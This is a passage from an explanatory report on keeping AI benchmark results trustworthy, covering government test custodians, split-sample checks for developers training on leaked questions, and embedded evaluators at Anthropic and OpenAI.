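A government custodian avoids this conflict because it does not need developers' donations. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) reports that in July the US standards agency NIST began testing volunteers' models on hidden data in an isolated environment. The first three tasks involve images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. A government custodian may still face political pressure, and a voluntary program can't test the models of companies that don't take part.

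### Questions on a developer's servers

A developer's promise not to keep test data is hard for outsiders to verify. The custodian can avoid relying on it by running the test in an enclave, as AVERI did with Gemini, or by running the model on its own machines if the developer has released the weights. When neither is possible, the custodian has to limit the damage that could result if the developer keeps the data.

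A custodian could test whether a developer keeps the questions it receives or trains on them. The custodian would divide its questions at random into two groups and send the developer only the first. When the developer's next model came out, the custodian would test it on both groups. A clearly higher score on the first would suggest that the developer had kept the questions or trained on them. FrontierMath has too few questions to detect a modest effect this way, but AILuminate's 12,000 prompts might be enough.

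A developer's abuse filters would normally block an account that sent thousands of dangerous prompts, so MLCommons plans to send them through special channels that each developer has approved. The developer will then know which requests belong to the test, and could answer them with a more cautious model than its customers get. AILuminate's rules forbid this. To get the evidence needed to enforce them, MLCommons could send a small random sample of the prompts through ordinary customer accounts and compare the answers.

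### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A custodian that holds the questions still can't see how many private tests a developer ran before the official one, or whether the developer's training data contains old questions. An evaluator working inside the company could look into both.

Developers have gradually given outsiders more access. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of unreleased models since GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw written reasoning, and a wide range of confidential information. METR wrote the public report itself, but each company decided which of its confidential information METR could include.

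In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

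The scope of an agreement may matter more than the redactions. An evaluator allowed to examine a model but not its training records can't search those records for leaked questions. Timing also matters, because customers deciding whether to rely on a new model's score need to hear about a leak before they buy.
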